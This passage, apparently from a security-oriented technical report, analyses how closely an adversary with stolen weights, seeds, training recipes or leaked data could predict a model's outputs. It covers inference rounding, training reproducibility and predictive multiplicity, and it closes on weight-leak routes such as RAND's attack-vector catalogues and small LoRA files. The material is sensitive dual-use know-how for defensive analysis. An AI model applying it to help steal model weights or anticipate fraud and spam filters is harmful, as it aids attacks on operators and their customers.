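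If rounding flips one token in a thousand, about 37% of 1,000-token answers will match in full, as the last row of the table shows. In the Feynman experiment, even the most common answer made up a much smaller share of the runs. It is hard to tell from a single prompt whether this is typical, because one or two close ties early in an answer are enough to split the runs into many groups.

An adversary might do better with a list of likely answers than with a single prediction. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, but the 1,000 answers about Feynman at temperature zero included only 80 different ones. The number of those 80 that appeared only once would indicate how likely the next answer was to be on the list, but the company's post does not report it.

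### Number formats and hardware

The Feynman experiment varied only the load on one system. Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, which may differ between an adversary's computer and the original. They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on maths and programming problems at temperature zero. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

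DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model from Pape and colleagues' comparison of engines, answered each of 500 problems 12 times across different configurations. In BF16, at least two of the 12 answers differed somewhere for over 90% of the problems, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. The BF16 figure overstates how often a given copy would fail, because an adversary has to match only the configuration that the service uses.

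Yuan and colleagues examined the points where the answers split. In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, and that small difference changed the rest of the answer.

The DeepSeek model's answers to the same 500 problems differed greatly in length between configurations, with an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the figure was 53 tokens. Reasoning models write more tokens, so at least one is more likely to change, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. An adversary will therefore probably predict a reasoning model's text less accurately, even with the correct weights.

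They did not test models above 70 billion weights, and the leading commercial models may behave differently. There is some evidence that size matters little. Fu and colleagues measured how much the probabilities of the most likely tokens changed over 50 runs with other questions in the same batch. The changes were about the same for versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights, for models from four companies, and for GPUs from Nvidia and Huawei.

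What made a difference was the probability itself. Rounding noticeably changed probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens at a temperature of 1, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_1 − z_2))

If rounding raises the difference between the scores by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while one of 99% only becomes 99.1%.

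A single run on the copy therefore gives the adversary a good idea of where rounding could change the prediction. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, rounding will almost certainly not change a greedy answer, but if two tokens have about 0.47 each, the adversary needs to prepare for both. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could estimate how reproducible an answer is from one run instead of many.

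How batch size affects rounding noise is less clear. Fu and colleagues, using one GPU and batches of 2 to 16, found that the noise grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8 to 32, found more noise in smaller batches. The different setups may explain the disagreement. For now, an adversary can't assume that a service is easier to predict when traffic is low.

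### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Operators can remove the effect of the load by always adding numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines identifies three operations in a typical language model that involve long sums and need a fixed order: rescaling the numbers between layers, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant, because its sums get longer as the text grows. Suppose a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is split among four cores. The usual method gives each core 250 tokens, but the boundaries would move if the number of cores changed. The batch-invariant method fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With pieces of 256 tokens, there are always three full pieces and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

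Batch invariance slows generation. With one GPU and the small model Qwen3-8B, the standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention program took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard version. The company had not put much effort into optimizing it, so the slowdown may well shrink.

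Yuan and colleagues propose reducing the rounding errors instead. Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed between configurations.

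| Method | What it removes | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch-invariant programs | effect of load on one type of hardware and software | all 1,000 answers identical | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 |
| FP32 throughout | most effects of load and hardware | 2.2% of problems with differing answers | twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | most effects of load and hardware | under 3.4% of problems with differing answers | 34% less memory than FP32 |

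The first method guarantees identical answers only as long as the hardware and software stay the same. An adversary could use it to predict every word with the correct weights, a temperature of zero, and the same GPU type and software versions as the service.

Operators may want repeatable arithmetic anyway, because it makes bugs easier to find and can help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from the rewards they earn, often with one program for generating and another for learning. When Thinking Machines trained a model this way without correcting for the rounding differences between the two programs, the model's performance collapsed partway through. When both programs used identical arithmetic, it trained smoothly. A company that adopts repeatable arithmetic for these reasons also makes its service easier to predict for anyone who has stolen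 the weights.

### Agreement when the seed is known

If an adversary knows the weights and the seed, rounding differences are the only remaining obstacle to predicting the exact words. Researchers have measured how well a copy does in this case because a company checking its own servers has the same information. The company reruns the model with the recorded seed and compares the tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested how often rerunning a model reproduces the same tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts at a temperature of 1, then reran the model with the same seed. In some cases, the original answers came from different GPUs or another inference engine. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, usually only two or three tokens were plausible choices.

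At each position in this test, the researchers gave the copy the server's text up to that point and had it predict only the next token, so one mismatch did not affect later predictions. A copy writing a whole answer on its own would diverge from the server's text at the first mismatch. At the 98% per-token match rate, it would reproduce about 13% of 100-token answers in full if mismatches were equally likely at every position. The real share may be higher because mismatches probably cluster in some answers.

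Sampling makes some mismatches unavoidable, even when no two tokens are tied. In the earlier example, "Queens" covered the line from 0 to 0.5, and the random number, 0.62, was far enough from both ends of "Manhattan" that a little rounding didn't change the word. If the number had been 0.501, rounding that raised the probability of "Queens" to 0.502 would have changed the word from "Manhattan" to "Queens". When several tokens have a sizeable probability, the random number will occasionally fall this close to a boundary.

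The seed still makes a large difference. Karvonen and colleagues score each token by how far it is from the one the copy would have picked, with zero for a match. For Qwen3-8B, at least 99% of tokens scored zero to two decimal places in every honest configuration they tried, across two types of GPU and two engines. When the server used a different seed from the copy, at least a tenth of the tokens scored 1.56 or more. Going by the table, a mismatch rate of 10% would make even a 100-token answer practically impossible to predict exactly.

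The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was less predictable. When Hugging Face's program generated the text and vLLM checked it, the largest mismatches were about the same size as those caused by deliberately storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits. At least with this model, knowing the seed does not make up for using a different program.

Rinberg and colleagues arrive at a similar figure. To detect an intruder who hides stolen weights in a model's ordinary answers, they need to know how much untampered answers vary when the seed is fixed. In their tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, rounding could have changed the token at only about 2% of positions. This result does not independently confirm that of Karvonen and colleagues, since four of the five authors worked on both papers.

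They also sent one prompt 1,000 times, with the same seed, to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model whose servers they did not control. They arranged the answers as a tree, in which answers share a branch until the first token where they differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had one continuation.

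Once an answer has split off from all the others, every later token raises these percentages by adding a point that cannot fork, so they don't measure how often two answers agree. Rinberg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to the load and hardware of a commercial service. The Feynman experiment makes this plausible, but the models also differ, and a fair comparison would run the same model in both places.

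### Predicting a decision instead of the words

Many adversaries only need to predict a model's decision, not its exact words. A fraudster wants to know whether the model will approve a claim, and a spammer wants to know whether it will flag a message. Many differently worded answers can lead to the same decision, so the probability of a decision is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that lead to it.

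Without knowing the random seed, the adversary can estimate how likely the deployed model is to reach a particular decision by running the copy repeatedly. Suppose they run it 200 times on the same insurance claim, and it rejects the claim in 190 of the answers, each time in different words. They have almost no chance of predicting the exact text of the deployed model's answer, but they can expect a rejection with a probability of about 95%.

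If the model's whole answer is a single label, one run is enough, because the copy gives the probability of each label. When the copy gives "spam" a probability of 0.9, the prediction "spam" is right 90% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the prediction is right unless rounding changes which label is most probable, and that is very unlikely when the gap is so large.

There is less evidence about a model's decisions than about its wording. The best comes from Yuan and colleagues, who ran a DeepSeek model on 500 maths problems in 12 configurations. The model's text differed between configurations for over 90% of the problems, but its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points. Most of the differences in wording therefore probably did not change whether the final answer was right.

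On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. Rounding matters more there, presumably because the model is often close to the limit of what it can solve, so a different line of reasoning can change the result.

Average accuracy was steadier with random sampling. The researchers ran each model four times on the 500 problems at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged its accuracy. Across configurations in BF16, this average had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone with a copy could therefore accurately predict how often the service would solve such problems.

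These are averages, but an adversary usually cares about one particular case. More individual answers may change than the accuracy suggests, as in Pape and colleagues' comparison, so a standard deviation of one point doesn't mean that 99% of the decisions were the same.

In the Feynman example, the model gave his birthplace as either "Queens, New York" or "New York City". The tokens differ, but Queens is part of New York City, so an adversary who needed to predict only the birthplace, not the exact words, would have been right all 1,000 times.

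A small difference in wording can have larger consequences in an agent, a system in which a language model also takes actions such as searching a database or editing a file. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes a text, a program converts the text into an action, and the model receives the action's result before it writes again. Different texts may produce the same action, so a copy can predict the right action even when it gets the words wrong. But once it gets an action wrong, its next input also differs from the original model's.

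An agent may respond differently each time a customer asks for a refund. In one run it asks the customer a question, in another it looks up the account first, and in a third it passes the case to a human. If a copy predicted each action correctly 95% of the time, it would predict all 20 actions in a sequence correctly only about 36% of the time.

The copy also needs the results of the agent's actions, which come from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database entry from changing. An adversary who predicts on Monday that the agent will grant a refund may be wrong on Tuesday because the customer's account has changed.

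## Can the training data alone rebuild the same model?

With most neural networks, a copy retrained on the target's data gives the same answer as the target on most ordinary inputs but fails to reproduce many of the target's mistakes. To get the same weights, an adversary would have to repeat the original training run exactly, including the random numbers and the rounding.

### What a training run depends on

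Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error on the batch changes with each weight. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

new θ = θ − η · g(θ, B)

where B is the batch, g is the average gradient over the batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

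The training data determine only which examples can appear in B. To repeat the run, the adversary also needs:

- the architecture and the training code, including any preprocessing
- the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data
- the initial weights, which are random
- the order of the examples
- any random changes to the examples, such as flipping or cropping pictures (data augmentation)
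- any randomness inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step
- the software and hardware, which affect how the computer rounds

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a position paper by Hatta (2026), argues that developers of open AI systems should make them exactly rebuildable. Hatta points out that when training is spread over many machines, the random numbers depend on how the software schedules the work as well as on the seed. A dataset that is only equivalent to the original will not produce identical weights either, so the model cannot be rebuilt exactly from a leak that is missing some files.

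The adversary also has to pay for the training. Jagielski and colleagues cite a hardware cost of $61,000 for one training run of a Google model that has 340 million weights and is tiny compared with today's leading models.

### How a small difference grows

It may seem that an adversary who gets almost everything on this list right should end up with almost the same model. A model with a single weight w shows why this can fail. Suppose its training error is

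L(w) = (w² − 1)² / 4

The error is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, with a local peak at w = 0. The gradient is w³ − w, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with w + 0.1 · (w − w³). While w is close to zero, each step multiplies it by about 1.1. A run that starts at 0.001 passes 0.5 in just under 70 steps and settles at 1, while a run that starts at −0.001 settles at −1. Both runs reach zero training error, but their weights start 0.002 apart and end 2 apart.

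If the error has only one lowest point, the gap shrinks instead. With L(w) = (w − 1)² / 2, each step moves w a tenth of the way towards 1, so all runs converge to w = 1.

Summers and Dinneen (2021) demonstrated this growth in a real network in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it twice with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run, they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

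The accuracies of the two models differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. After all 500 passes, they were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a random weight each time, the finished models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of test images. When they varied all the sources of randomness at once, the models disagreed on 10.7%. For this network, an adversary who got everything right except the last digit of one starting weight would predict the outputs hardly better than one who used completely different random numbers.

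Linear models are an exception, because their training error has a single minimum. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, no prediction on the test set changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. The fraud classifier from the earlier example is essentially a linear model, so an adversary with the bank's training data, preprocessing and training settings could probably rebuild it almost exactly.

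In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training a small change matters. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, changed one copy's weights slightly, and continued training both with identical randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the effect shrank rapidly as training went on. They judge whether two solutions differ by the barrier between them, which is the largest rise in error on a straight line between the two sets of weights. In the one-weight example, the barrier between −1 and 1 is the hump at zero, where the error is 0.25.

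Using a wider or shallower network, or raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, made training more stable but did not remove the early instability. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, even though one might expect this from the early steps of the one-weight example.

Summers and Dinneen found that the start of training mattered less. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and introduced randomness only afterwards, yet final accuracy varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let random differences accumulate until the end of training. An adversary who stole a half-trained model would usually face accumulating random differences too, so it is unclear how much the model would help them.

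### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues measured how much randomness in training limits a copy. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, because models train on it quickly. They had the target model label a set of images, trained copies on those labels and repeated each run ten times. Some copies shared the target's initial weights, its data order or both.

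They compared the models on ordinary test images, adversarial examples and random noise. They made the adversarial examples by changing the brightness of each pixel in the test images by up to 25 of 255 levels, in the direction that raised the target's error. The table shows how often the models agreed.

| Inputs | Same initial weights and data order | Same data order only | Same initial weights only | Neither |
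| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

With both the initial weights and the data order fixed, the only remaining randomness was in the GPU's arithmetic, which still made the models disagree on 6.3% of test images. Fixing both improved agreement by only 0.3 percentage points on test images, compared with 6.5 points on adversarial examples and 5.5 on noise. Fixing only one did not help. The paper gives no error margins, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

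Agreement was highest on the most typical examples of each class. An adversary looking for unusual inputs that the target handles badly would therefore do worse than the figure for test images suggests.

Jagielski and colleagues concluded that even an adversary with the exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%, but this is too strong as a general rule. The experiment used one small dataset and models that were right about 90% of the time, and more accurate models can disagree on fewer inputs. The copies also learned from labels produced by the target, while someone who stole the training data would have the original labels. Finally, the researchers describe the figures as agreement among the ten copies but interpret them as fidelity to the target, which should be similar but is a different measurement.

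### How often two training runs agree

Later studies repeated this kind of comparison on larger datasets. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured "churn", the share of inputs on which two trained models disagree (100% minus fidelity). For a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with GPUs, churn was 7.7% when only the data order was the same, 5.9% when only the initial weights were the same, and 3.7% when both were.

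The initial weights made a clear difference here, while in Summers and Dinneen's experiments every source of randomness had about the same effect. This may be because the networks and training settings were different. Kwok and colleagues found that such settings affect stability.

All these studies found that the GPU alone causes substantial differences. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that their models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.027 with different seeds and 0.02 with fixed seeds. During training, the order of addition can depend on which core finishes first, which almost never happens during text generation. Summers and Dinneen explain that cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations for GPUs, normally uses faster methods whose results vary slightly from run to run. In one of their tests, a single operation's output varied by 0.003%.

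A useful baseline for judging a retrained copy as a predictor is one that always gives the right answer. Like Copy B in the earlier example, this baseline has a fidelity equal to the target's accuracy. The first two rows of the table use results from Summers and Dinneen, and the other three use results from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, all with nothing held fixed between runs.

| Images and network | Fidelity of the right answers | Fidelity of a retrained copy |
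| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ResNet-56 | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-v2-50 | 76.0% | 84.8% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals), ResNet-v2-50 | 61.0% | 73.0% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the retrained copy was no better overall than the right answers. On ImageNet and iNaturalist it was clearly better.

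The copy is useful mainly because it reproduces some of the target's mistakes. In experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, when one model misclassified an image, a model from a second training run gave the same wrong answer 46% of the time on CIFAR-10 (with a ResNet-56), 31% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet. When the first model was right, the second agreed with it 97%, 89% and 94% of the time on the same three datasets. Either model could be the target, so a mistake that an adversary finds in a retrained ImageNet copy has a 55% chance of appearing in the target.

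An adversary can improve these odds by training several copies and relying on the predictions they share. Predictions that a copy makes with high confidence should also be more likely to match the deployed model's. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models are less likely to disagree when both give their top class a larger lead over the runner-up, provided that the models' probabilities are no further apart.

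If an operator trains a model with the method Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose for reducing churn, someone who steals the training data and the method can make a more faithful copy. The researchers want models to give consistent answers after retraining so that a medical diagnosis, for example, does not depend on the random numbers used in training. They train two models side by side, penalize differences between their predictions, reward confident predictions and keep one of them. This reduced churn between independent runs from 15.2% to 11.1% on ImageNet and from 5.7% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10.

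Small disagreements between copies of a language model add up over an answer. Summers and Dinneen trained a language model on a standard collection of text, and two training runs disagreed on the most likely next word 17.4% of the time. At that rate, a retrained copy would match the target's most likely word ten times in a row only about 15% of the time, if each word had the same chance of matching. The model was tiny and is long outdated, and a better one would probably agree with its copies more often.

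### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) define predictive multiplicity as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. They study this disagreement as a property of the prediction problem rather than of the training run.

In the paper's simplest example, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people in each combination. People with exactly one feature belong to the class "+", and the others to "−". No linear model can classify all four groups correctly, but four models each classify three groups correctly.

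| Features | Correct class | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | − | − | − | − | + |
| second only | + | + | + | − | + |
| first only | + | + | − | + | + |
| both | − | + | − | − | − |

Every model is 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree about 50 people. Marx and colleagues define discrepancy as the largest share of predictions that could change if another model of similar accuracy replaced the current one, which is 50% here. They define ambiguity as the share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model. It is 100% here, because each group gets a conflicting prediction from at least one model.

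As with fidelity, the models' error rates limit the discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the current model) + ε

where ε is the extra error allowed in the replacement. In the example the error rate is 25% and ε is zero, so the discrepancy is as large as it can be.

Marx and colleagues also applied these measures to COMPAS, a dataset on whether people accused of crimes reoffended. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These are worst cases, since they searched for the models that disagreed most. An adversary who simply trained a model on the data would usually end up closer to the target.

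The COMPAS models were linear, but their results are consistent with Summers and Dinneen's finding that linear models hardly vary between runs. A fixed training method can produce the same model every time even if many others are almost as accurate. An adversary who has the data but uses a different method may arrive at one of those others, so the training settings can matter even for models that are insensitive to random numbers.

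Two models can also agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still give different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two classifiers that assign the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. An operator who acted on every risk above 30% would act on only the second score, so a copy that matched all the target's labels could still mispredict the operator's decision.

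In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Test scores then give the developer no reason to prefer one of these models, but the models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

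D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seeds. All were about 75.9% accurate, but two of them disagreed on an average of 16.0% of the test images. The researchers then tested them on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. For the 113 classes in both datasets, pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 24.5% of the ImageNet images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. A copy retrained with a different seed would therefore have predicted, on average, fewer than half of the original classifier's answers on those ObjectNet images.

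The seed also affected the models' accuracy on damaged images. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the original images. An adversary could not tell from a single retrained copy whether the target was unusually weak on pixelated images.

Linear models can also be underspecified if the developer had to choose between almost interchangeable features. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of closely related genetic variants. The models performed similarly on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people outside the mainly British training population. Someone who copied such a model from the raw data without knowing which variants it used could therefore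 see no problem on the British test data and still mispredict the model's outputs for other people.

### Repeating a training run exactly

All these differences disappear if every ingredient stays the same. Bhojanapalli and colleagues achieved this on CPUs by reusing the same initial weights and the exact sequence of training images, including their random alterations. The models had zero churn, and their weights were still identical after 10,000 steps. On GPUs with the same settings, the weights diverged within 100 steps.

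GPUs can also repeat a run if the programmer turns off the operations whose results vary between runs. Summers and Dinneen did this for cuDNN, which made it about 15% slower. They had to do this for their one-bit experiment, because otherwise they could not have attributed the differences to the changed bit.

Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and a commercial one in 2022. Their method records and replays the software's random choices, and patches the operations whose results vary on the hardware. Hatta also reports that the developers of the SGLang inference engine worked with a project called slime to extend batch-invariant arithmetic to reinforcement learning, which made that kind of training fully reproducible.

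According to Hatta's summary of the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, training can be repeatable on a given platform and software release, but generally not across GPU types or framework versions. An adversary with newer hardware than the developer's may therefore fail to repeat the run even with all the files. The slowdown from making training deterministic can also be much larger than 15%. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Stochastic CHAOS*, an argument against making language models deterministic, and conclude that fully deterministic training can have severe overheads. In practice, researchers usually train several times with different seeds and report the average.

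Cost is a further obstacle to rebuilding the largest models, for adversaries as well as researchers. Hatta considers it unrealistic at 2026 prices to demand that a model with a trillion weights be fully reproducible, and suggests starting with small language models, which researchers can retrain on an ordinary budget.

Most importantly, the original run must have been repeatable. The variation in cuDNN has no seed to steal, because a programmer can only turn it on or off. If the developer left it on, not even the developer can reliably repeat the run. A thief who has all the training data, the code and every seed will still get only a retrained copy.

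If the developer made training exactly repeatable, the complete recipe is as useful to an adversary as the weights, except that the adversary must pay for the computation to retrain the model. Keeping the random seeds secret would add little protection, because they may be easy to guess or listed in a leaked configuration file. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, used 0 for both of their target's seeds. A developer who makes training repeatable, perhaps so that auditors can check how a model came about, should therefore protect the recipe as carefully as the weights.

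### Refitting a public base model

Many developers download a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Jagielski and colleagues note that many image classifiers are made this way, as are language models built on BERT, a public model from Google. If the fine-tuning data leak, the adversary can download the same base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, and the copy starts from the same weights as the target.

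The copy should also be closer to the target, because the base model has already passed the early phase in which tiny differences have the largest effect. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely such copies agree. They took one large image classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, using different seeds and three ways of setting the initial values. The table compares these models with the 50 trained from scratch.

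| Models | Accuracy on ImageNet | Disagreement on ImageNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Disagreement on ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 75.9% | 16.0% | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuned from one base model | 86.2% | 6.4% | 52.0% | 25.3% |

A refitted copy would therefore have a fidelity of about 94% on ordinary photographs and 75% on unusual ones. The improvement comes partly from the fine-tuned models being larger and more accurate, since models that make fewer errors have fewer chances to disagree. The ratio of disagreement to error rate on ImageNet also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46, so the shared starting point probably helped too, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

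The remaining differences can matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a public image model ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial values at the fine-tuning stage. For two of these models, the relation between predicted risk and the true frequency of disease was almost the same on the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth. Someone who refitted the model from leaked hospital data and checked it only on the four familiar camera types would not have seen this difference.

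For language models, the advantage of a shared base is less certain. Kwok and colleagues found that stability varied greatly between tasks, and that more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable in fine-tuning. They also cite work by Juneja and colleagues, in which training noise alone caused fine-tuned language models to reach separate solutions with a barrier between them. A barrier shows that the weights differ in an important way, but it does not measure the share of answers that differ. An adversary could estimate the fidelity of a refitted chatbot by fine-tuning the base model twice and counting how often the two copies agree.

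## How do weights and training data leak through staff, servers and suppliers?

Developers usually share a model or its training data with other companies. One company may label the training examples, another may rent computers to the developer, and a third may run the finished model to answer customers' requests. An adversary who can't get into the developer's own systems may be able to get the weights or the data from one of these companies or its employees.

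### Who holds which part of a model

The table lists the main parties, what they may hold, and how a leak would help someone who wants to predict the model's outputs.

| Party | What they may hold | What an adversary could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's staff | weights, training data, code, settings | any of the ingredients, including the seeds |
| Data vendors and labelling contractors | examples, labels, instructions for labellers | training data for a retrained copy |
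| Authors of open base models and libraries | base weights, tokenizers, model code | a public starting point that nobody needs to steal |
| Cloud and inference hosts | weights, datasets, prompts, settings, customers' requests | an exact copy and most of what it takes to run it |
| Model hubs | private models and datasets, access tokens | weights or training data |
| Customers and research partners | weights for testing or private use | an exact or quantized copy |
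| Phones and other devices | weights and preprocessing code | an exact copy, as with NeuralHash |

A leak from one party rarely supplies everything an adversary needs. Suppose the bank from the earlier example pays a contractor to label 100,000 past payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and pays a hosting company to run the finished classifier. If the contractor's files leak, an adversary can train a copy on them. Because the classifier is linear, the copy should come close to the original, even if the adversary doesn't know about the rescaling step. If the bank multiplies the third feature by 1.2 and then by a weight of 0.5, a copy trained on the raw feature will learn a weight of about 0.6. But the contractor's files don't show that the bank blocks payments with a score of 0.7 or more. The hosting company knows that threshold if its servers apply it.

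Leaked labelling instructions can help an attacker even without the training data. A spammer who reads that contractors must mark every message with a shortened link as spam can expect a filter trained on those labels to block such messages.

Weights are the most valuable item for most thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, points out that reproducing a leading model takes huge amounts of data and computation, while running a stolen one takes only the weights, the architecture and enough computing power. The report cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it, an engineer can remember it, and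 a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Training data are harder to guard because, as RAND notes, developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, and so never have exclusive control of them. A competitor may be able to buy part of the same dataset legally, but even the whole dataset would usually yield only a retrained copy of the model.

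The size of a model affects how easily its weights can leak. RAND expects the weights of leading models, which take up terabytes, to be easier to monitor than smaller files. Copying a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes and can be copied over the same connection in 19 minutes.

A fine-tuned model can be much smaller still. In low-rank adaptation, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning, the developer leaves a table of base weights W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

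W′ = W + B · A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together contain only 131,072, or 1/128 as many. When the base model is public, anyone can download W, so a thief who steals just B and A for each corrected table has an exact copy of the fine-tuned model. If these files add up to 100 megabytes, copying them takes eight seconds.

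### RAND's catalogues of attack routes

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors (ways to get at the weights of a leading AI model) in nine categories. These include running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, entering a building, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or deceiving staff. The report divides attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations, and estimates how likely each level is to succeed with each vector.

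The published estimates are rough averages of experts' opinions. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It asked experts to rate the feasibility of attacks, showed them tentative scores, and held workshops where they could argue about the scores. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong.

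RAND looked for a documented real-world use of each attack vector against any digital system, not only AI models. It also included vectors without public evidence if most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or if several experts reported secret cases. The list therefore shows how someone could steal a model, but not how often anyone does. An easy attack can still be rare because few people have a reason to try it.

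A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems and lists 44 attack vectors. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Employees may also give it away by accident, for example in a conference talk. The study's participants rated recruiting or deceiving staff, and exploiting weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

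For someone trying to predict a model's outputs, design knowledge is less useful than the weights. It mainly helps fill gaps in a leaked training recipe. An adversary who has the dataset but not the learning rate, the order of the examples or the method of data augmentation could learn some of these from a careless engineer, but probably not all of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also relied on expert judgement, so their ratings aren't frequencies either. Public incident reports show what has leaked in practice, though victims may never notice or disclose some thefts.

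### Leaks by people with permission to use the weights

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

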